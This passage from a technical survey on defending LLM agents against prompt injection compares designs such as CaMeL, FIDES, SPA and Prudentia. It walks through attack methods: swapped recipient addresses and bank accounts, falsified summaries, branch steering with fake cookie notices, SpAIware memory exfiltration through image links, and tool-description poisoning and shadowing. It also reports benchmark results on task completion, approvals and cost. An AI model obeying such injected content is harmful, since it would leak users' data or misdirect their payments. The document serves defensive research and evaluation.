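If the planner never sees tool results, text in an email or web page cannot make it choose a new tool call. Foerster and colleagues call this guarantee control flow integrity. The injected email in the Project X task would therefore not change the plan.

Text hidden from the planner still supplies arguments, shapes summaries, affects which branch a program takes, and reaches the user's screen. An attacker who can't add an action may be able to corrupt one that the user asked for. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, whose planner can inspect variables, still allowed practical attacks when they turned off its policy checks.

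### A correct plan with the wrong address

In the earlier Bob task, an injection in the meeting notes can make the quarantined model return mallory@example.net instead of bob@example.com. Both are valid email addresses, so a controller without further rules sends the document either way.

Both addresses came from the notes, so both are untrusted, and labels alone don't distinguish them. The table compares rules that the controller could apply to the recipient.

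| Rule for the recipient | The attack | The honest email to Bob | Legitimate tasks that the rule also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address must come from a trusted source | Refused | Refused | Answering a customer who left an address in a web form; inviting everyone listed in a shared agenda |
| The address must be in the user's contacts | Refused, unless the attacker is a contact | Runs if Bob is a contact | Writing to anyone for the first time |
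| The recipient must already be entitled to read the document | Refused, unless the document is public | Runs if Bob already has access | Sharing a private file with someone new |
| The user must approve an untrusted address | The user decides | The user decides | None, if the user judges correctly |

For this task, changing the plan works better than any of these rules. The user's request already names Bob, so the program can look up his address in the user's contacts and take only the document's name from the notes. The address is then trusted, as long as outsiders can't add or edit contacts. This doesn't help when the address appears only in the notes.

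An injection could also make the quarantined model return the salary file's name as the document's name, and Bob would then receive that file at his real address. A rule on the recipient's integrity would not detect this, but a check on who may read the file would detect it if Bob isn't entitled to read it.

Girrens and Wang point out that an attack on a tool call's argument doesn't need an injected instruction. Suppose an invoice lists the attacker's bank account. The quarantined model reads the number correctly, and the agent pays the invoice, as the user asked. A detector that looks for hidden commands would miss this attack because the invoice contains none. The controller could compare the number with the account the company has on file for that supplier, but it would then have to hold payments to new suppliers, and to old ones that have changed banks, until a person confirmed them.

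Strict rules stop many ordinary tasks, because these often depend on values that outsiders provide. SPA's label checks stop it from completing so many AgentDojo tasks for the same reason.

### False summaries and copied secrets

An attacker can also corrupt text the user wants to send. If Priya asks to send a summary of ten supplier emails, one hostile email could make the quarantined model report that every delivery is on time. The recipient is right and the summary is correctly labeled untrusted, but the controller can't block untrusted message bodies without blocking every summary of outside email.

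As in the earlier spam example, passing the model one email at a time limits a hostile email to falsifying its own summary. But combining ten summaries into one paragraph takes another query, and any injected text that made it into a summary could affect that query too. Sending the final summary with links to the original emails at least lets Priya check the important claims.

The quarantined model can also leak private data if it receives that data in the same query as an attacker's text. Dongol models an agent that gives the quarantined model an email and the user's private notes, asks it to write a reply, and sends the reply to the email's author. Normally, the reply uses only the email. If the email contains an injection, the model quotes the notes in the reply, and the planned call sends them to the attacker.

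Labels like CaMeL's prevent this leak. The answer is labelled private because one of its inputs was private, so the controller blocks it. The controller also blocks the legitimate reply, even though that reply contains nothing from the notes. A better plan would leave the notes out of the query if the reply doesn't need them.

### Branch steering

When a program branches on an answer from the quarantined model, a false answer can select a harmful branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They also use the term for deceiving the model about where to click.

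A test on CaMeL-NOVA, a computer-use agent, assumed that the attacker controlled part of a web page, such as an advertisement, knew the user's task and could roughly predict the plan. Programs that browse the web usually begin by looking for a cookie notice to dismiss. The attacker put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model returned the fake notice's position. The program clicked there, as planned, and the browser opened the attacker's site.

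Foerster and colleagues then added two cross-checks, which stop the run if they detect an attack. In one, a second model uses the page's underlying structure to check whether the proposed click fits the instruction. The other adds a model from a different vendor that examines the screenshot.

| | Page structure only | Page structure and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tested | Fake notice in an image advertisement | Fake notice in an advertisement with its own page code |
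| Attacks caught | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks wrongly stopped | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Harmless browser tasks wrongly stopped | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The false alarms are cumulative over five attempts at each task. On the first attempt, the structure check stopped none of the eight browser tasks and the combined check stopped two. In nearly all the false alarms, the check mistook a genuine cookie notice for a fake one. The detection rates are imprecise, since six out of ten is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Comparing the columns doesn't establish which check is better, because each check faced a different attack.

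These results probably overstate how well the checks work, because Foerster and colleagues had tuned them to look for attacks in advertising banners. Broader checks would catch more kinds of attack but stop more harmless tasks. In a separate demonstration, they altered the pixels of a banner so that the quarantined model clicked on a particular drug instead of the natural products database and gave a plausible reason for the click. Both checks accepted it. The attack used the internal weights of UI-TARS, and Foerster and colleagues did not show that it works on a closed model.

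Rules on arguments can restrict who receives an email, but they work poorly for clicks. The arguments of `click(x, y)` are coordinates that the quarantined model has read from an untrusted screen. A rule requiring trusted arguments would block every such click, and a list of permitted coordinates would be useless because a click's effect depends on the page. The coordinates would have to be translated into an action, such as "confirm the payment", before a rule could be useful. Foerster and colleagues leave this translation to future work, and it would still have to rely on what the screen shows.

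Narrower questions may help. The fake notice in the image advertisement failed when the program searched only for elements of type "button", because an image can't contain one. Restricting which websites the browser may open could also stop the redirection, regardless of the quarantined model's output.

The harm branch steering can do depends on the user's task. One false answer is enough to send the agent to another site or make the task fail. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in at the right moment, and at least two consistent false answers, such as ones about the recipient field and the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something and later sends something, and has to corrupt both steps. A user who asks the agent to look up a fact is therefore much better protected than one who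 asks it to pay bills.

### Misleading the user

An attacker can still trick the user into carrying out the harmful action. If an email hidden from the planner gives a false phone number for the bank and the agent displays it, the user may call the attacker and read out a password. No tool call takes place, so the controller has nothing to refuse. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless, but note that a developer who disagrees can also have the controller check policies before it displays a reply.

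If the controller blocked every reply containing untrusted data, the agent couldn't answer questions about email. The controller can instead mark the untrusted parts of a reply, name their source and display links as plain text, but users may stop noticing the marks.

An attacker can still influence the approval step that is supposed to stop the attack, because the approval screen may show text the attacker wrote. Suppose a payment screen shows the invoice's description, "Acme, October invoice", in large type and the account number in small type. If an attacker wrote the invoice, the user sees the attacker's description most prominently when deciding whether to approve the payment. The screen should most prominently show the values that determine what the call does, and show where each came from.

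The image leak described earlier doesn't require the user to do anything. In an attack called SpAIware, which Dongol models, a document caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages. Software that loads images automatically therefore has to treat displaying a reply as a tool call with an outside recipient.

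### What the choice of calls reveals

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking with suitable policies can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that differ only in their secrets, and write *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ to mean that their public parts are equal. Let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls along one path that the agent can take. Explicit secrecy requires that

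if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

for every such *g*. In other words, running the same calls on different secrets must leave the same public result. Copying a secret into a public message breaks this rule, because the message then depends on the secret.

Explicit secrecy holds the path fixed, so it doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which path the agent took. Dongol gives an example with CaMeL-style labels. The quarantined model reads an attacker's email together with the user's private notes, and the program sends the attacker "1" or "0" depending on the answer. The planner wrote both messages in advance, so both are public and the controller allows either. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes. The attacker then learns one bit about the notes, even though each path satisfies explicit secrecy.

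The guarantee also does not cover timing or the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues accept these gaps to keep the agent usable. Designers of many ordinary programs that track sensitive data, including web browsers, make the same compromise.

CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close the gap left by branches, but Dongol has not modeled it. Where the task allows it, a simpler precaution is to keep private data out of any query whose answer decides which visible call runs.

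### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys injections

Since noninterference is too strict a requirement for a useful agent, Dongol proposes asking only whether injections make the agent reveal more than it otherwise would. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controller, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

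Write *A*(*s*, *u*) for what the attacker observes when the real agent runs with secrets *s* and attacker-written input *u*, and *R*(*s*, *u*) for the same with the reference agent. In simplified form, the condition is that for any secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ and any input *u*,

if *A*(*s*₁, *u*) ≠ *A*(*s*₂, *u*), then *R*(*s*₁, *u*′) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *u*′) for some input *u*′

Suppose an email containing injected instructions makes the agent send the user's calendar to the attacker. If the user has authorized the agent to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the agent passes the security test, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar with a genuine request. If the injection also makes the agent include a password-reset code, the agent fails, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

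The main theorem is about what Dongol calls a fence, a rule that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted data. If the controller withdraws every tool that an injection could call by the first untrusted read, and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection asks for a single call, and that the times at which the model obeys an injection don't depend on secrets or on the controller's responses. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. According to Dongol, FIDES's rule that consequential actions need a trusted context works as a fence when one label covers the whole context.

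Dongol also examined 25 small agents that represent different defenses. Ten are secure, though some of them only against the attack he modeled. Nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on further assumptions. The table lists some of the results.

| Defense | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before the first untrusted read | Secure | The controller denies every injected attempt to send |
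| Withdraw it after the email has arrived | Leaks | An injected call can run before the withdrawal |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model complies | Marking doesn't restrict what the model can do |
| Have the user approve the next use of a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use up the approval |
| Have the user approve the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can time the messages | Only the approved text can go out, but an injected call can make it go out early |
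| Quarantined model without labels | Leaks | The model can quote private notes in its answer |
| Quarantined model with labels | Secure, unless refusals reveal the refused request | The controller refuses every private reply, honest ones included |
| The same labels, with a branch on the answer | Leaks | The choice between two public messages reveals a bit |

Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all the results, which take up about 31,600 lines. Dongol generated the proofs with help from an AI coding tool and checked by hand that the formal definitions match those in the paper. Machine checking makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but it can't establish that a deployed agent behaves like the model. The small agents are simplified tests, not the actual code of CaMeL or FIDES.

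An agent judged "secure" may also still send a document to the wrong address. In the Bob task, an attacker who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with another. An honest quarantined model would return the false address, and the reference agent would send the document there. The definition lets the reference agent receive a different input, so an injection that sent the document to the same address would apparently not count as an additional leak. Even with relative security, the system therefore needs a rule on who can receive the document.

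The definition can also accept an agent that leaks much more than the reference agent does. Suppose the agent is supposed to tell an outsider only whether a guessed code is correct, but an injection makes it send the whole code. The agent still passes because, for any two codes, there is a guess to which the reference agent would give different answers. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen independently of the secret.

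The theory covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes a folder without revealing anything falls outside it. It also requires a plan that is fixed before the first untrusted read, so it fits CaMeL and SPA better than agents that choose each call after reading earlier results. A controller that refuses every call is relatively secure but useless, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

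### Malicious tool descriptions

These attacks all start from data that a tool returns, but an attacker can also use a tool's description. The planner is given tool names and descriptions so that it can decide which tools to call. Whoever writes a description can therefore place text directly in the planner's context, even if tool results are hidden. Costa and colleagues assume that descriptions are trustworthy, which is reasonable for tools the developer wrote but less so for tools from an unfamiliar provider.

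Dongol models two reported attacks. In tool poisoning, a malicious provider's description causes the agent to pass the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, to the provider's tool. In shadowing, the malicious provider's description causes the agent to misuse a different tool, for example by sending the user's email to the attacker through a trusted mail service. Withdrawing only the malicious provider's tools doesn't stop shadowing, because the harmful call uses the trusted service.

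In Dongol's model, a defence stops both attacks by treating descriptions as untrusted data and withdrawing every tool except the one that writes to the user's chosen recipient. But the model assumes that the plan was fixed before the descriptions were read. In the reported shadowing attack, the language model itself planned the redirected email, so this defence would block the email and the intended recipient would get nothing.

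SPA has an optional mode, based on an earlier system called ACE, that keeps tool descriptions away from the planner. The planner sees only the user's request and specifies the tools it needs, such as one that finds an invoice by supplier. A later stage matches these specifications to installed tools, and SPA ends the request if it finds no match. Girrens and Wang report that failed matches are the main limit on what this mode can complete. An attacker could presumably still write a malicious tool's description to match a specification, but the description could no longer change the rest of the plan.

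A malicious tool can misuse any data the plan legitimately passes to it. The controller should therefore count the tool's provider as a recipient when it checks who may read an argument. A developer can also review each tool's description before installing it and have the controller reject any later change to that description.

### Additional measures for each attack

| Attack | Property it breaks | Additional measure |
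|---|---|---|
| Wrong address, account number or file name in a planned call | Integrity of arguments | Take the value from the user's request or a trusted record, or ask the user |
| False or incomplete summary | Integrity of content | Query each source separately and link to the originals |
| Private text copied into an outgoing answer | Confidentiality, through a direct flow | Keep private and untrusted data in separate queries; check who may read the answer |
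| False answer that selects a harmful branch or click | Integrity of branch conditions and click positions | Require approval for consequential calls inside the branch; restrict which websites the browser may open |
| Misleading text, links or approval screens | Integrity of the user's decisions | Show where text came from, and give the values that matter most prominence |
| Image in a reply that sends data when it loads | Confidentiality, through a direct flow | Block automatic loading of images, or check it as a tool call |
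| Inference from which calls ran | Noninterference, though not explicit secrecy | Label everything in a branch with the sources of its condition |
| Inference from timing or visible refusals | Noninterference, though not explicit secrecy | Send messages on a fixed schedule and hide refusals from outsiders |
| Malicious tool description | Control flow integrity | Review descriptions and block later changes, or plan without them |
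| Malicious tool code | Confidentiality of its arguments | Treat the tool's provider as a recipient |

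## Measuring the cost in completed tasks, approvals and computing

A controller that blocks attacks also blocks some legitimate work, and hiding data from the planner makes planning harder even when the controller blocks nothing. The agent may fail tasks, interrupt the user for approval or use more computing, and reducing one of these problems often makes another worse.

### The AgentDojo tests

Costa and colleagues measured task completion on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments (40 office, 20 travel, 16 banking and 21 Slack). It also has 36 injection tasks, each with a goal for the attacker, such as inviting someone to the user's Slack workspace. To test security, Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. They used the same style of attack throughout, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and tells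 the agent exactly which ones to call.

AgentDojo has no security labels, so the ones described earlier were added. These labels went only one level deep, so a record nested inside another got a single label for all its fields.

They also checked every reported attack success by hand, because AgentDojo's automatic scoring was unreliable. AgentDojo reported three successes against FIDES with its policy checks on, and they rejected all three. Some of the successes they rejected across the tests were scoring errors, where AgentDojo counted a tool call that the controller had blocked. They rejected others because they did not count the outcome as harm, such as a calendar event with no participants, which their policies allow, or an injection that only made the agent praise a travel destination. Their zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policies they had written. A company whose agent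 recommends hotels might well count the praise as a successful attack.

The table shows confirmed injections for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and average task completion without attacks for both GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Each average weights the four environments equally.

| Planner | Confirmed injections, GPT-4o | Completion, GPT-4o | Completion, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
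| Shared history, no checks | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Shared history, with checks | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Variable passing, no checks | 0 | 46.5% | 18.1% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Without checks, FIDES allowed 21 injections because its planner, unlike the variable-passing one, could inspect untrusted text and then call any tool.

Attacks also lower the completion rate of an unprotected agent. With injections in the data, GPT-4o with a shared history and no checks completed 72.0% of user tasks, about 12 percentage points fewer than without injections. FIDES with checks stayed at about 50%. In these tests, the controller reported refused calls to the planner instead of ending the run, so the planner could try something else.

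### What each gap measures

Subtracting one row of the table from another isolates a particular cost or benefit. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-4o | o1 | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a shared history to FIDES, both without checks | −23.7 | −6.4 | The difficulty of working with variables |
| Adding checks to FIDES | −10.6 | −16.8 | Legitimate work that the policies stop when untrusted data starts out hidden |
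| Adding checks to a shared history | −42.4 | −39.6 | Legitimate work that the policies stop when the planner reads everything |
| From a shared history to FIDES, both with checks | +8.1 | +16.4 | The benefit of hiding data once the policies apply |

Costa and colleagues report the last row as 8% and 16% more tasks. The relative gains are about 19% and 37%.

The first row shrank with o1 because o1 used variables and the quarantined model more reliably, but the checks reduced task completion by more. Without checks, FIDES with o1 completed 78.8% of the banking tasks, although only about 56% of those tasks are data-independent. It must therefore have completed many tasks in which the planner needs information from the data before acting, and the policies block many of those. A better model removes the failures caused by mishandling variables, but the controller still blocks forbidden calls.

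The 46.5% for variable passing with GPT-4o is misleading. Only about 21% of tasks, averaged over the four environments, need nothing more than variable passing. Much of the remaining score came from lucky guesses, such as choosing the right hotel without seeing any ratings, and from tasks in which the correct response was to do nothing. Costa and colleagues write that variable passing performs well with o1, but their tables give 18.1% overall and 2% in travel. The overall figure is close to what a planner that never guessed would achieve.

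### Failures caused by the policies and by the model

The policies should allow FIDES to complete every data-independent task, so the share of those tasks in each environment is a rough ceiling on its completion rate. FIDES can exceed that ceiling because it can also complete a data-dependent task if it makes no forbidden call after it inspects the data.

| Share of tasks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
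|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Completed by FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Completed by FIDES with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Completed by a shared history with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |

FIDES completed nearly all the banking and Slack tasks that the policies allowed, so most of its failures there were unavoidable under those policies. In office and travel tasks, GPT-4o's mistakes caused most of the failures. It mixed up variable names, made unnecessary calls that tainted its context, and used the quarantined model correctly in only some runs.

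With GPT-4o, FIDES with checks failed about 47 of the 97 tasks on average. Costa and colleagues classify only 20 of the tasks as data-dependent, so at least 27 of the failures were on tasks that the policies should have allowed. This suggests that most of the failures were unintended, although the paper says most were intended. Better instructions or a newer model may fix the unintended failures, while the intended ones require a different policy or a person's approval. Costa and colleagues also tuned FIDES's instructions on the office tasks and reused them elsewhere, which may have hurt results in the other environments.

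Travel is the only environment where a shared history with checks did better than FIDES. Many travel tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so a tainted history restricts the planner little, and the planner avoids the trouble of using variables. With o1, the shared history's lead shrank from 32 points to 7.

SPA, the agent that plans each request in advance, loses more runs to its policies. Girrens and Wang report that, with label checks on, about 53% of its AgentDojo runs stopped at a check before any tool ran. Only 37% reached execution, compared with 81% without the checks.

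### Why approvals belong in the comparison

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that it is unfair to compare an unprotected agent that completes 84% of tasks with a protected one that completes 50%, because few people would let the unprotected agent run alone. GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads data freely but asks the user before other tool calls. Earlier tests didn't let the protected agent ask for approval, yet compared it with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would need approval for nearly every action that matters.

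The paper proposes two measures. Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of times that run *τ* needs a person to step in. For an agent with label checks, this is the number of calls that break a policy. For an agent without them, it is the number of consequential calls. If the agent produces run *τ*ᵢ for task *i*, out of *n* tasks, then

HITL load = Σ *v*(*τ*ᵢ), summed over the completed tasks only

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*τ*ᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

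HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a report | Yes | 0 |
| Forward an email | Yes | 0 |
| Book a room | Yes | 1 |
| Pay three invoices | Yes | 3 |
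| Reorganize a folder | No | 6 |

The HITL load is 4, because the six approvals in the failed task don't count. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 and TCR@2 are 60%, and TCR@3 is 80%, the same as with unlimited approvals.

HITL load can be misleading on its own. If the agent had failed to pay the invoices, its load would have dropped from 4 to 1, which looks like an improvement. The paper excludes failed runs because a user would probably notice that the agent was getting nowhere and stop it. But that user would already have answered some requests, and the researchers found that failing agents often kept attempting forbidden calls. HITL load therefore understates the real burden. TCR@*k* doesn't make failure look like an improvement, since a failed task always lowers it.

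### Approvals on four models

The table shows results for four agents, each run five times on AgentDojo. "Approve all" uses a shared history, and a person approves every consequential call. "Shared, labels" adds label checks and asks for approval only when a call breaks a policy. FIDES and Prudentia hide untrusted data from the planner, but only Prudentia's planner is given the policies and can ask for endorsement. The last column gives the total approvals across completed tasks.

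| Model | Agent | No approvals | At most one per task | Unlimited | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Approve all | 28.0% | 63.1% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | Shared, labels | 38.4% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Approve all | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Shared, labels | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
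| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Approve all | 32.8% | 62.9% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Shared, labels | 42.5% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 68.5% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Approve all | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Shared, labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
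| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without human approval, about the same as the 72.3% that the agent without labels completed with unlimited approvals. When both were allowed unlimited approvals, Prudentia needed about one for every 11 completed tasks, while the other agent needed about three for every four. The paper's headline gains over FIDES exclude GPT-5 and are up to 9 percentage points more tasks completed without approval and 1.9 times fewer approvals. With GPT-5, the gains are 15.6 points and a factor of 5.7.

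The best design depends on the model and on how many approvals the user will accept. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES and needed three times as many approvals. If the user accepts one approval per task, the best GPT-4o agent is the one that uses a shared history with labels. With the reasoning models, Prudentia completes the most tasks whether the user accepts zero or one approval per task. These models use variables well enough that hiding the data no longer reduces the number of tasks completed.

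Hiding data doesn't always reduce the total number of approvals. With o4-mini and GPT-5, FIDES needed slightly more approvals than the shared history with labels. However, it completed more tasks, and its approvals were concentrated in fewer tasks, so many more tasks needed none. Only Prudentia greatly reduced the number of approvals. It adds knowledge of the policies, a planning step and endorsement together, so these totals don't show how much each one contributes.

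The agents with a shared history ran on AgentDojo's own short instructions, while FIDES and Prudentia had long ones with worked examples. Some of the lead that FIDES and Prudentia had with unlimited approvals may come from their better instructions. The tests also involved no people. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and reject every attack, which tired users may not do.

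Label checks can replace only the approvals that exist to stop attacks. A person must still approve actions when a bank requires confirmation of every payment for legal reasons, or when a developer wants someone to catch the model's own mistakes.

### Completing more tasks by hiding the attack

Prudentia's developers also tested it on WASP, the benchmark that provides the simulated GitLab and Reddit sites mentioned earlier. WASP has 21 attacker goals and two user tasks, commenting and upvoting. The attacker puts instructions either in the text of a post or issue, or in a link that the text tells the agent to click. Combining the goals, tasks and two placements gives 48 tests on GitLab and 36 on Reddit. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker didn't achieve the goal.

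| Model and site | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Completion, unprotected | Completion, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GitLab | 20.8% | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, Reddit | 47.2% | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| o1, GitLab | 29.2% | 62.5% | 85.4% |
| o1, Reddit | 36.1% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini, GitLab | 14.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| o3-mini, Reddit | 61.1% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| o4-mini, GitLab | 25.0% | 64.6% | 72.9% |
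| o4-mini, Reddit | 52.8% | 36.1% | 63.9% |

Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack against it succeeded. It completed more tasks than the unprotected agent in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the other. The injected instructions often disrupted the unprotected agent's work but never entered the context of Prudentia's planner.

These conditions are close to ideal for hiding data, because neither user task is data-dependent. The pages also contained attacks, so the results show that hiding an injection helps when there is one, but they don't show that hiding data has no downside on ordinary pages. The approval counts also overstate Prudentia's advantage, because the unprotected agent needed approval for every click and keystroke, or about three approvals per task on GitLab.

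### Tokens, turns and time

Hiding data uses more computing because the planner needs extra turns to query the quarantined model, and each turn resends the conversation history to the planner. The table gives average costs per AgentDojo task for GPT-4o. The researchers estimated them from saved runs.

| Average per task | Shared history with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, banking | 1,024 | 7,747 | 22,578 |
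| Input tokens, travel | 2,880 | 16,537 | 37,249 |
| Input tokens, office | 4,273 | 8,552 | 22,423 |
| Cost over all four environments | 0.75 cents | 2.2 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Turns over all four environments | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

FIDES used about twice as many input tokens as the shared history on office tasks and more than seven times as many on banking tasks. The long instructions probably explain much of the difference, since they make up a larger share of the input on short tasks. The cost rises less than the token count because the provider can reuse, or cache, its processing of text it has already received. On travel tasks, about 84% of FIDES's input tokens were cached.

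Failed tasks cost money too, so a better measure is the cost of all runs divided by the number of completed tasks. With unlimited approvals, this is about 1.1 cents for the shared history with labels, 3.7 cents for FIDES and 7.4 cents for Prudentia. These amounts are small compared with the value of a few seconds of a person's time, but they add up for a company that runs millions of tasks. The researchers couldn't estimate full costs for reasoning models, on which Prudentia does best, because they hadn't saved the reasoning token counts.

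They didn't record running time either, but they report the number of turns, which tracks it closely. With o4-mini, the averages were 4.5 turns for the shared history with labels, 5.7 for FIDES and 9.6 for Prudentia. Neither FIDES nor Prudentia was built for speed. FIDES makes one tool call at a time, although current models can request several at once. It also asks the quarantined model one question at a time, although it could combine questions.

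Wang and colleagues measured time on GPT-4o-mini, though for defenses that leave tool results in the history. Task Shield, which uses another model to check whether each action serves the user's request, took 3.1 times as long as an unprotected agent and used 1.8 times as many input tokens. Progent, which enforces rules about which tools may run, took 79% as long as the unprotected agent but completed fewer than 30% of the tasks. It was faster because it refused so many requests early, which lowers the average time per attempt even though those tasks aren't completed.

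### Newer tests

Most of these results come from models that have since been replaced. In one of the most recent studies, *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the FIDES approach to browser agents and tested it on five frontier models. Their system hides both untrusted and confidential parts of a web page, which it identifies from labels that website operators add to the page's code. It asks the user about any action that breaks a policy.

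The SPIDES evaluation used 28 purpose-built, linked websites with 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Whenever a model's input contained untrusted content, the attacker could choose the model's output, so the results didn't depend on whether a particular injection fooled the model. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Against SOPGuard, a defense that asks for approval when data moves improperly between websites, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Against UCM, which hides user-generated content but doesn't protect confidential data, 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded.

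SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks. When Zverev and colleagues added approvals to the other two defenses so that all three gave the same guarantees, SPIDES completed more tasks than either on every model, with at most eight approvals per task. Eight is a lot for one request. The test also relied on correct content labels, which real websites don't yet provide, so it doesn't show how well SPIDES would work on today's web.

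*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads untrusted data in a temporary copy of the conversation and returns only an answer in a fixed format. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true attack success rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or about 0.2% here. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and a determined attacker would try others.

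### Testing one's own agent

The published figures can help developers choose which designs to try, but they need to run their own tests because the results depend heavily on the tasks, the model and the policies.

1. Collect about 100 real requests and sort them into those that only pass data along, those that need the quarantined model, and those in which the next call depends on what the data says. Wang and colleagues list five things that an agent may have to take from the data: which tool to call, a value for an argument, the answer to an if-then condition, the result of a calculation, or instructions that the user has told it to follow. They argue that existing benchmarks, AgentDojo among them, lack such tasks. Costa and colleagues count 20 in AgentDojo, so the two groups evidently draw the line differently, but a test needs examples of all five.

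2. Label the data and write the policies before anyone writes the attacks, and have different people do the two jobs. This avoids the exact match between labels and attacks in the FIDES tests.

3. Run at least four versions of the agent: a shared history and hidden data, each with and without checks. Use the same model for all of them and spend equal effort on their instructions. The four completion rates then give the gaps described above. Adding a version whose planner knows the policies shows whether the model can plan around them.

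4. Run every task several times on harmless data and several times with attacks. With 100 tasks and a completion rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a difference of 3 points means little. Comparing two versions task by task reduces the noise.

5. Test the controller against a model that the attacker fully controls. Replace the quarantined model's answers with the worst ones that its output format allows, such as a false "true", the attacker's address or the name of a private file. If the planner has inspected untrusted text, replace its next tool call too. This tests the policies even if the current model happens to resist the injections.

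6. Check what actually changed in the mailbox, account or file system. A blocked call is not a successful attack, and a false summary may be one even though no forbidden tool ran. Decide beforehand whether to count it.

7. For every failed task, record whether a policy stopped it, the model misused a variable, or something else went wrong. For every run, record the approvals, the tokens (including cached and reasoning tokens) and the elapsed time. Include the failed runs, because the user waits for those too.

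8. Plot completion against the number of approvals allowed per task, and decide how many interruptions users will accept before looking at the curve. Then show real users a mixture of legitimate and malicious approval requests, and count how many of the malicious ones they approve. If they approve one in five, a design that sends every attack to the user for approval has an attack success rate of 20%.

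## Keeping the shared history and defending it by other means

Hiding tool results from the planner does little harm when a task needs little from them, as is the case for most AgentDojo tasks. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works, so an agent can look both capable and secure by sticking to its first plan. AgentDojo completion rates may therefore understate how much hiding data would hinder an agent with more open-ended work. A developer of such an agent may prefer to let the planner read everything and limit the danger in other ways.

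### What the planner gains by reading results

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general-purpose agent has to revise its plan during a task. A missing software package or a retired programming interface can break a fixed plan even without an attacker. The agent's permissions may also have to change, because nobody can list in advance which files and logs a debugging session will need.

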